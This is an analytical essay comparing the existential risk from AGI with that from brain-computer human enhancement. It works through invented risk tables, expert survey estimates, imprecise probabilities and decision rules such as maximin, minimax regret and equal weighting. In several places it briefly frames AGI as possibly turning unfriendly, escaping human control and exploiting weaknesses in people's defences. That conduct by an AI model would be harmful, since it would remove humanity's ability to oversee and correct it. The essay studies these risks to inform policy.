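Adding the risk from enhancement to the risk from AGI overstates the total if both figures include the same catastrophe. For example, augmented researchers might build an AGI and lose control of it, and the AGI might then kill everyone. Someone could count this as an enhancement catastrophe, because it would not have happened without the augmented researchers, and again as an AGI catastrophe, because an AGI killed everyone.

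Counting each catastrophe once, under the technology that carries out the harm, avoids this. The deaths in this example count as AGI risk. So would a massacre that an obedient AGI carried out on an augmented tyrant's orders, since U includes misuse. If an AGI designed an implant and the implant's user then destroyed humanity without the AGI's help, that would count as enhancement risk.

This rule divides up the total risk, but it doesn't show how much danger either technology adds. Measuring that requires comparing the total risk with and without the technology. *HIA and X-risk part 2* similarly judges enhancement by its net effect on everything it speeds up or slows down.

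The two methods can give opposite rankings, for example when ordinary people would rarely build a dangerous AGI but augmented people often would. The catastrophe counts below, for 100 such possible futures, are invented.

| What people develop | Carried out by AGI | Carried out by augmented humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both technologies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| AGI only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Enhancement only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

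When both technologies exist, AGI carries out four times as many catastrophes as augmented humans do, so AGI is the greater danger under the simple rule. But preventing enhancement would avoid nine of the ten catastrophes, while preventing AGI would avoid eight, so enhancement is slightly worse by that standard. Adding the nine and the eight would count seven catastrophes twice, because those seven need both technologies and preventing either one would avoid them.

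The simple rule suits someone who wants to know what kind of disaster to prepare for. A government deciding whether to allow enhancement needs to compare the total risk with and without it, and that comparison can also favour enhancement. If augmented humans caused two catastrophes in 100 futures but their work on alignment reduced those caused by AGI from ten to four, enhancement would be dangerous in its own right but still lower the total from ten to six.

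## Comparing the risks when the probabilities are unknown

Nobody can measure B, U or N for either technology, but people can say which values they find believable and work out what those values imply. The ranges below are only illustrations. B is the chance of reaching dangerous capability by 2050.

| | AGI | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| B | 80–99% | 1–30% |
| U | 5–90% | 5–50% |
| N | 10–90% | 2–50% |
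| Risk once built (U × N) | 0.5–81% | 0.1–25% |
| Total risk (B × U × N) | 0.4–80% | 0.001–7.5% |

Each lowest product comes from multiplying the lowest values, and each highest product comes from multiplying the highest values. Multiplying wide ranges produces an even wider range. AGI's highest total is 200 times its lowest, and enhancement's highest total is 7,500 times its lowest.

The totals overlap between 0.4% and 7.5%, so someone could put the risk from AGI at 1% and the risk from enhancement at 5% and stay within both ranges. If B is left out, the totals still overlap, between 0.5% and 25%.

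### Published estimates of AI catastrophe

Expert surveys are one possible way to narrow these ranges. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, thousands of AI researchers answered questions in 2023 about human extinction or a similar outcome. The median probability they gave was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. Only some versions had a 100-year time limit.

People who work on the danger give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. All had been invited to a summit on such risks, so they were probably more worried than most AI researchers. Their question was also broader, because it included people losing control of their future without dying out. Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for AI over a century falls between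 the two medians.

All these figures lie within the illustrative range for AGI, and the 5% median also lies within the range for enhancement. Most cover a longer period than the example does, so the same people would presumably give somewhat lower figures for 2050.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes the researchers behind the 2023 survey warning that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that speculation about the far future distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint could be valid even if the 5% estimate is roughly accurate.

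The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. The answers are hard to compare with estimates of extinction because this threshold is lower.

There seems to be no similar survey about augmented humans. The nearest published figure is Rafferty's estimate of 0.9% to 5.4% for a permanent dictatorship that uses brain implants. That estimate leaves out the danger from an augmented person who turns unfriendly, so comparing it with the surveys would compare one kind of BCI catastrophe with every kind of AI catastrophe.

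### Using a set of probabilities instead of one

One response to not knowing a probability is to stop insisting on a single number for it. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to defend 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would do no better.

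Imprecise probabilities represent a person's uncertain beliefs with a set of probability functions. Each function assigns a definite probability to every outcome, and the set contains all the functions that the evidence does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and suspends judgement where they disagree.

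A set of probabilities can show a difference in evidence that a single number can't. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses has good evidence that the probability of heads is 50%. Someone with a coin of unknown bias might also say 50%, but only because they have no reason to favour heads over tails. Using a set, the first person would still say 50%, while the second would say anything from 0 to 100%.

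People seem to treat known and unknown odds differently. Daniel Ellsberg devised a problem in which an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, blue and yellow, the first choice requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r. Both choices make sense for someone who is cautious about unknown odds. A simpler explanation may be that people often suspect a stranger offering a bet has rigged it.

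Evidence can still change an imprecise opinion. Suppose researchers discover something four times as likely if AGI were going to turn unfriendly as if it were not. Applying Bayes' rule to each function would move the range for U from 5–90% to about 17–97%. But a range of 0–100% would stay the same, because the rule leaves functions at 0 and 100% unchanged and the others still fill the space between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia. A person who claims to know nothing about U therefore can't learn from evidence of this kind without first ruling out the extremes.

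### How a ranking can survive overlapping ranges

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature could be between 5 and 25 degrees in a valley and between 1 and 20 degrees on the hill above it. The ranges overlap, but someone who knows that the hill is always colder can still rank the two temperatures. The risks of brain-computer enhancement and artificial general intelligence may be connected in a similar way, because the same beliefs about human nature, technology and government affect our estimates of both.

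Here is an invented committee of three people whose opinions span the ranges for risk once built.

| | AGI: U | AGI: N | AGI: U × N | Enhancement: U | Enhancement: N | Enhancement: U × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 81% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The pessimist's figure for enhancement is 50 times the optimist's figure for AGI, but no one on the committee thinks enhancement is riskier. In general, if U and N are both no higher for enhancement than for AGI under every function in the set, their product is also no higher under every function, and the ranking holds however wide the ranges are.

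The same committee would also agree about total risk, because the highest B for enhancement, 30%, is below the lowest for AGI, 80%.

But one reasonable dissenter would end the agreement. Suppose a fourth person trusts the tools for inspecting and retraining AI, and expects strongly enhanced brains to be hard to keep sane and harder to restore. They might give AGI the optimist's U of 5% and N of 10%, but set both at 30% for enhancement. Enhancement would then have a risk of 9% once built, against 0.5% for AGI. Its total risk would also be higher, unless its B were below about 5%.

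Ranking the two technologies therefore requires deciding whether the evidence rules out views like the dissenter's, but it does not require narrowing every range. That decision depends on the grounds for judging U and N, not on a rule for handling probabilities.

### Elga's objection to imprecise probabilities

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would always have precise probabilities, because otherwise they could turn down a certain gain. He uses the toothpaste example to introduce the opposing view.

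He imagines two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone who takes both is certain to gain $5. The person offered the bets knows from the start that they will get both offers, one right after the other, and that they will learn nothing about the weather in between.

Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with a precise probability takes at least one of them. But suppose a person's probability runs from 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth taking at some probabilities in that range and not at others, so it seems reasonable to refuse it. The same is true of Bet B. But a person who refuses both gives up a certain $5.

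A government could make the same mistake with the two technologies. It might reject a programme that helps only if AGI becomes unfriendly, then reject another that helps only if it doesn't, even though their combined benefits were certain to exceed their combined cost.

One remedy is to act on the midpoint of the range, which here is 45%. Elga replies that evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% can hardly require someone to bet as though it did. The remedy is also ambiguous for the risks in the example. The midpoint of AGI's range for U × N is about 41%, but multiplying the midpoints of U and N gives about 24%. A person using midpoints would have to decide which figure to act on.

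Another remedy is to think ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains how this works for someone who judges each option by the lowest expected gain that any function in the set gives it. If they have already taken Bet A, taking Bet B as well guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves them with a lowest expected gain of minus $5, so they will take it. If they have refused Bet A, taking Bet B has a lowest expected gain of minus $7.50, so they will refuse it too. They can work this out before deciding about Bet A, so they are really choosing between both bets and neither, and they take both.

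Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that his original argument overlooked this, though he sees other problems with the rule. Mahtani thinks the reply still fails because people with imprecise probabilities would bet unpredictably, and someone who can't predict their own next choice can't plan around it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, instead defend imprecise probabilities by arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong.

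The dispute matters most when the best action depends on which probability function in the set is used. If AGI is the greater risk under every function, someone persuaded by Elga could pick any of them and reach the same ranking.

### Choosing which technology to build first

People who agree about the risks may still disagree about what to do, because the safer choice may have other drawbacks. Suppose a government can decide which technology the world develops first, and that the first one settles the outcome. This is a strong assumption, since each technology can change the other's risk, but it makes the choice easier to analyze. A technology "fails" if it turns unfriendly and nobody stops it.

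The losses below are also invented. Putting enhancement first always brings a loss of 10, because people wait longer for the cures and other benefits of a friendly AGI, and a further loss of 60 if enhancement fails. Putting AGI first brings no loss if it succeeds and a loss of 100 if it fails.

| Which would fail if it came first? | Loss from enhancement first | Loss from AGI first |
|---|---|---|
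| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Only AGI | 10 | 100 |
| Only enhancement | 70 | 0 |
| Both | 70 | 100 |

By the committee's figures, the optimist's expected loss is about 10.1 if enhancement comes first and 0.5 if AGI does. The moderate's expected losses are 12.4 and 20, and the pessimist's are 25 and 81. All three think AGI is riskier, but the optimist would still build it first because the danger seems too small to justify the delay.

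Greaves's *Cluelessness* describes several ways to handle such a split. On a liberal view, a choice is permissible unless some other choice is better according to every function in the set, so the government may put either technology first and gets no help in choosing. On a restrictive view, a choice is permissible only if no function favours another, so both of the government's options are forbidden. The paper also considers that there may sometimes be no definite answer.

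The cautious rule from the two-bets problem favours enhancement first, because its worst expected loss is 25, compared with 81 for AGI first. But the rule relies on the probability ranges, and someone who has no confidence in them may prefer a rule that needs no probabilities.

### Giving every possibility equal weight

The oldest such rule goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. When nothing makes one possibility more likely than another, the rule is to give them all the same probability and choose the option with the best expected result. In the example, pursuing enhancement first loses either 10 or 70, an average of 40, while pursuing AGI first loses either 0 or 100, an average of 50, so enhancement first is the better choice under this rule.

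The argument for equal weights is that any others would favour one possibility without evidence. *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Sinn, 1980) defends the rule more formally by showing that it follows from two of the axioms behind expected utility. This result applies to someone who knows all the possible states of the world and has no information about which are more plausible. It fits this case poorly, because people have some evidence about both technologies and may not have thought of every outcome.

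The main objection is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose the government distinguishes three ways that enhancement could fail, such as derangement, value drift and malevolence. If it gives these three failures and success equal weight, enhancement first has an average loss of 55, and AGI first is better, at 50. Dividing AGI's failure into three kinds as well would raise its average loss to 75 and put enhancement ahead again. The ranking changes even though neither technology has, because listing one technology's dangers in more detail makes it look worse.

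Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, accepts the objection but argues that every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance has the same problem. His proof can be illustrated with three options, X, Y and Z, whose prizes depend on the state of the world. States 2a and 2b come from splitting one original state in two.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
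|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

X pays 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while Y does the reverse. A person with no idea which state is more likely should value them equally. If dividing a state makes no difference, they should still do so after state 2 is divided into 2a and 2b. Z pays 2 in states 1 and 2a, and 1 in state 2b. Y and Z should also be equal, because exchanging the prizes in states 1 and 2b turns one into the other. X and Z should therefore be equal. But Z must be better than X, because it pays more in state 2a and the same in the other states.

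To escape the contradiction, one has to give up one of the assumptions. One could deny that Z is better than X, that two options equal to a third are equal to each other, that the comparison of two options should be independent of what else is available, or that exchanging equally mysterious states makes no difference. Gustafsson finds it more plausible that how the states are divided matters, which means that the objection to equal weights also rules out the alternatives to them.

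This still requires finding the right division. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different whenever some possible choice would have different outcomes in them, but notes that this would probably create an enormous number of states. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, suspects that it would also give terrible advice. Someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, would have to count each colour the next one might be as a separate state. Most of these colours are not black, so the person would bet against another black raven. When comparing brain-computer enhancement with AGI, an enormous list of imaginable disasters could likewise outweigh what people have learned.

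### Avoiding the worst loss

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a more cautious rule, which is to pick the choice whose worst possible loss is smallest. Enhancement first could lose 70 and AGI first could lose 100, so the rule selects enhancement first. Dividing the failure of enhancement into several kinds does not change this result, as long as each kind brings the same loss.

Wald adapted an idea from game theory. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that the decision-maker plays safe by treating nature as an opponent who will always do the most damage. This is usually a fiction, since natural forces such as the weather don't intend harm. It is less of a fiction for an unfriendly mind, which might look for the weakest point in people's defences. But such a mind does not exist until a technology has already turned unfriendly, so it can't cause the technology to turn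 unfriendly in the first place.

The objection to Wald's rule is that it ignores how likely the worst loss is. In Schwarz's example, two people find a discarded bag in a park. One offers to pay the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron marked with certain letters in green ink, in which case the other must pay a penny. Under the rule, the other person should refuse, because accepting could cost a penny and refusing costs nothing.

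Schwarz concludes that people can and should always assign probabilities, even vague ones, because every rule that doesn't use them is terrible. That seems right about the bag, but it is less clear how much it helps with AGI, because vague probabilities may leave the choice open, as they did for the committee.

A milder version, attributed to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. If the best outcome has a weight of w and the worst a weight of 1 − w, enhancement first has a loss of 70 − 60w and AGI first a loss of 100 − 100w. Enhancement first has the smaller loss when w is below 75%. The government would have to be very optimistic to put AGI first, but the rule provides no way to determine how optimistic it should be.

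### Avoiding the worst regret

Sinn credits Jürg Niehans (1948) and Leonard Savage (1951) with another rule, based on regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice loses and what the best choice would have lost in the same circumstances. One picks the choice whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

If AGI would fail and enhancement would not, putting AGI first loses 100 and putting enhancement first loses 10, so the regret from putting AGI first is 90. If enhancement would fail and AGI would not, putting enhancement first loses 70 and putting AGI first loses nothing, so the regret from putting enhancement first is 70. These are the greatest regrets for each choice, so the rule favours enhancement, which has the smaller one.

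The rule's appeal is that it does not blame a choice for losses nobody could have avoided. If both technologies would fail, for instance, the regret from choosing AGI is only 30. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. (After some of the failures considered here, there might be nobody left to justify them to.)

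The main objection is that an extra option can reverse the ranking of the others, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to build AGI sooner. The programme would gain 30 if AGI succeeded, because the benefits would come earlier, and lose 105 if AGI failed, because the catastrophe would also come earlier. The greatest regret from putting enhancement first would now be 100, since it could lose 70 when the crash programme would have gained 30. The greatest regret from putting ordinary AGI development first would stay at 90, and that from the crash programme would be 95. The government would then switch from enhancement to ordinary AGI development because of a proposal it rejected.

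*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) had already examined such rules through the axioms they satisfy. Gustafsson's proof shows that no rule can satisfy every attractive condition, so the government gains nothing by waiting for one and has to choose which conditions to give up.

### How much depends on severity

The choice of losses matters as much as the choice of rule. The figure of 60 assumes that a failed enhancement would be less bad than a failed AGI, perhaps because an augmented tyrant would still want living subjects. Someone who thinks that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, or that an augmented human could also kill everyone, might raise it to 100. In this table, the first number in each pair is for enhancement first and the second is for AGI first.

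| Rule | If failure adds 60 | If failure adds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40 and 50 | 60 and 50 |
| Equal weights, enhancement's failure divided into three | 55 and 50 | 85 and 50 |
| Worst loss | 70 and 100 | 110 and 100 |
| Worst regret | 70 and 90 | 110 and 90 |

With the higher figure, every rule in the table favours AGI. The result changes at 80 for undivided equal weights and for regret, and at 90 for the worst loss. The rules would therefore not protect a government that misjudged how bad an augmented tyrant would be.

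The committee is less sensitive to the change. If the loss from enhancement's failure increases by 100, the expected loss from putting enhancement first rises to 14 for the moderate and 35 for the pessimist, still well below the 20 and 81 they expect from putting AGI first. The optimist still prefers AGI. The members' estimates of likelihood limit the effect of a severe but less probable failure, so even vague probabilities can be more useful than none.

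### Outcomes nobody has thought of

All these methods start from a list of possible outcomes, and the list may be incomplete. A mind far cleverer than any so far might cause a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, for example by keeping billions of people alive in permanent misery. If the government listed this outcome only for enhancement, the worst-loss rule would favour AGI. If it assumed that either technology could cause an unlimited loss, the rule would no longer favour either one.

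Equal weighting has a different problem. It divides the probability equally among the outcomes, but nobody knows how many unknown outcomes there are. Someone with a set of probability functions could reserve, say, between 0 and 5% for "something else", but would still have to guess how bad it might be. At 5%, an unforeseen loss of 1,000 would add 50 to the expected loss, enough to reverse the moderate's or the optimist's choice.

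Some people conclude that an impartial person can never justify preferring one action to another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title with Elga's paper, rejects this conclusion because the argument for it relies on imprecise probabilities. But requiring a precise probability only makes the person put a number on their guess about what has been left out, without revealing what it is.

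A government that expects surprises has a reason to prefer reversible choices, since it could then respond to an outcome it had failed to list. This reason is weaker if the first technology settles the outcome, because the government could not change course later.

### Cluelessness about the long run

Even a complete list of catastrophes would leave out most of a decision's consequences. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are almost entirely ignorant of the consequences of what they do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarise his reasoning: many actions affect which people will be born, and those people's actions affect who is born later, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

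Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people slightly and may lead some of them to conceive a different child that night. The good and bad effects over the centuries probably won't cancel out. If each effect is like an independent step forwards or backwards, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps.

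Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. Greaves replies that people can act on expected consequences without knowing the actual ones. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, but so might walking past her, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value. This relies on a limited form of equal weighting, which she thinks is justified when two stories match in every relevant way.

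*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, similarly argues that enormous invisible stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

But Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Giving people bed nets prevents children from dying of malaria, and also affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. These arguments don't match each other the way the two stories about the dictator do, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. She calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than she believes.

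Whether to develop enhancement first looks like a complex case. There are reasons to think that augmented researchers would make AGI safer, and different reasons to think they would bring dangerous AGI sooner. There is no generally accepted way to weigh these reasons against each other, and deciding by coin toss would ignore them all.

Cluelessness is a smaller obstacle to ranking the risks themselves. Judging which technology would make the whole future better requires knowing such things as who will be born in the 23rd century and what they will do, but judging which is more likely to cause human extinction does not. A person could therefore be fairly confident that AGI is the greater danger and still have little idea which technology the world should develop first.

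### Plans that fail if one forecast is wrong

Yudkowsky faced this kind of uncertainty in 2008 and judged plans partly by what would happen if his forecasts were wrong. For this reason, he refused to rely on augmented humans, and he applied the same standard to plans that would fail if enhancement arrived before AI.

He also saw few circumstances in which neglecting safe AI could help. If AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement, augmented people could take over the work later, and the earlier effort would have done no harm. But waiting years to start the work could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier.

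This approach shows a weakness in the example, where the government could decide which technology came first. In practice it can only try. If it tries to put enhancement first and AGI arrives anyway, it may lose 10 from the delay and another 100 from an unfriendly AGI. The worst loss from trying is therefore 110, against 100 for putting AGI first, so the worst-loss rule now favours AGI even though enhancement is no more dangerous than before. The regret rule still favours enhancement, with a largest regret of 70 against 90 for AGI, because the regret from a failed attempt is only 10. But that figure is right only if AGI would be no more dangerous after a failed attempt. If alignment researchers had stopped work to wait for augmented colleagues, the regret could be as high as 110, since an AGI that would otherwise have been friendly might turn out unfriendly.

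Yudkowsky's approach needs less information than the formal rules. It requires knowing only that the chance of AI arriving first is too high to ignore, and every function in the illustrative set gives a chance that high. But the approach can't rule out every plan that depends on a forecast, because that would rule out all plans. Work on safe AI, for example, might have proved too difficult to finish in time.

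It is useful to ask whether a plan would leave people worse off if its forecast were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares now support a plan in which governments stop frontier AI development while enhanced researchers work on alignment. This would achieve little if governments refused to stop development, but the enhancement work need not make an AI catastrophe much more likely, provided that others keep working on alignment and the enhanced people don't speed up AI themselves. A plan that moved researchers from alignment to building implants would leave people worse off if AGI arrived before the implants were ready, because the world would have neither the enhanced people nor the alignment work those researchers could have done.
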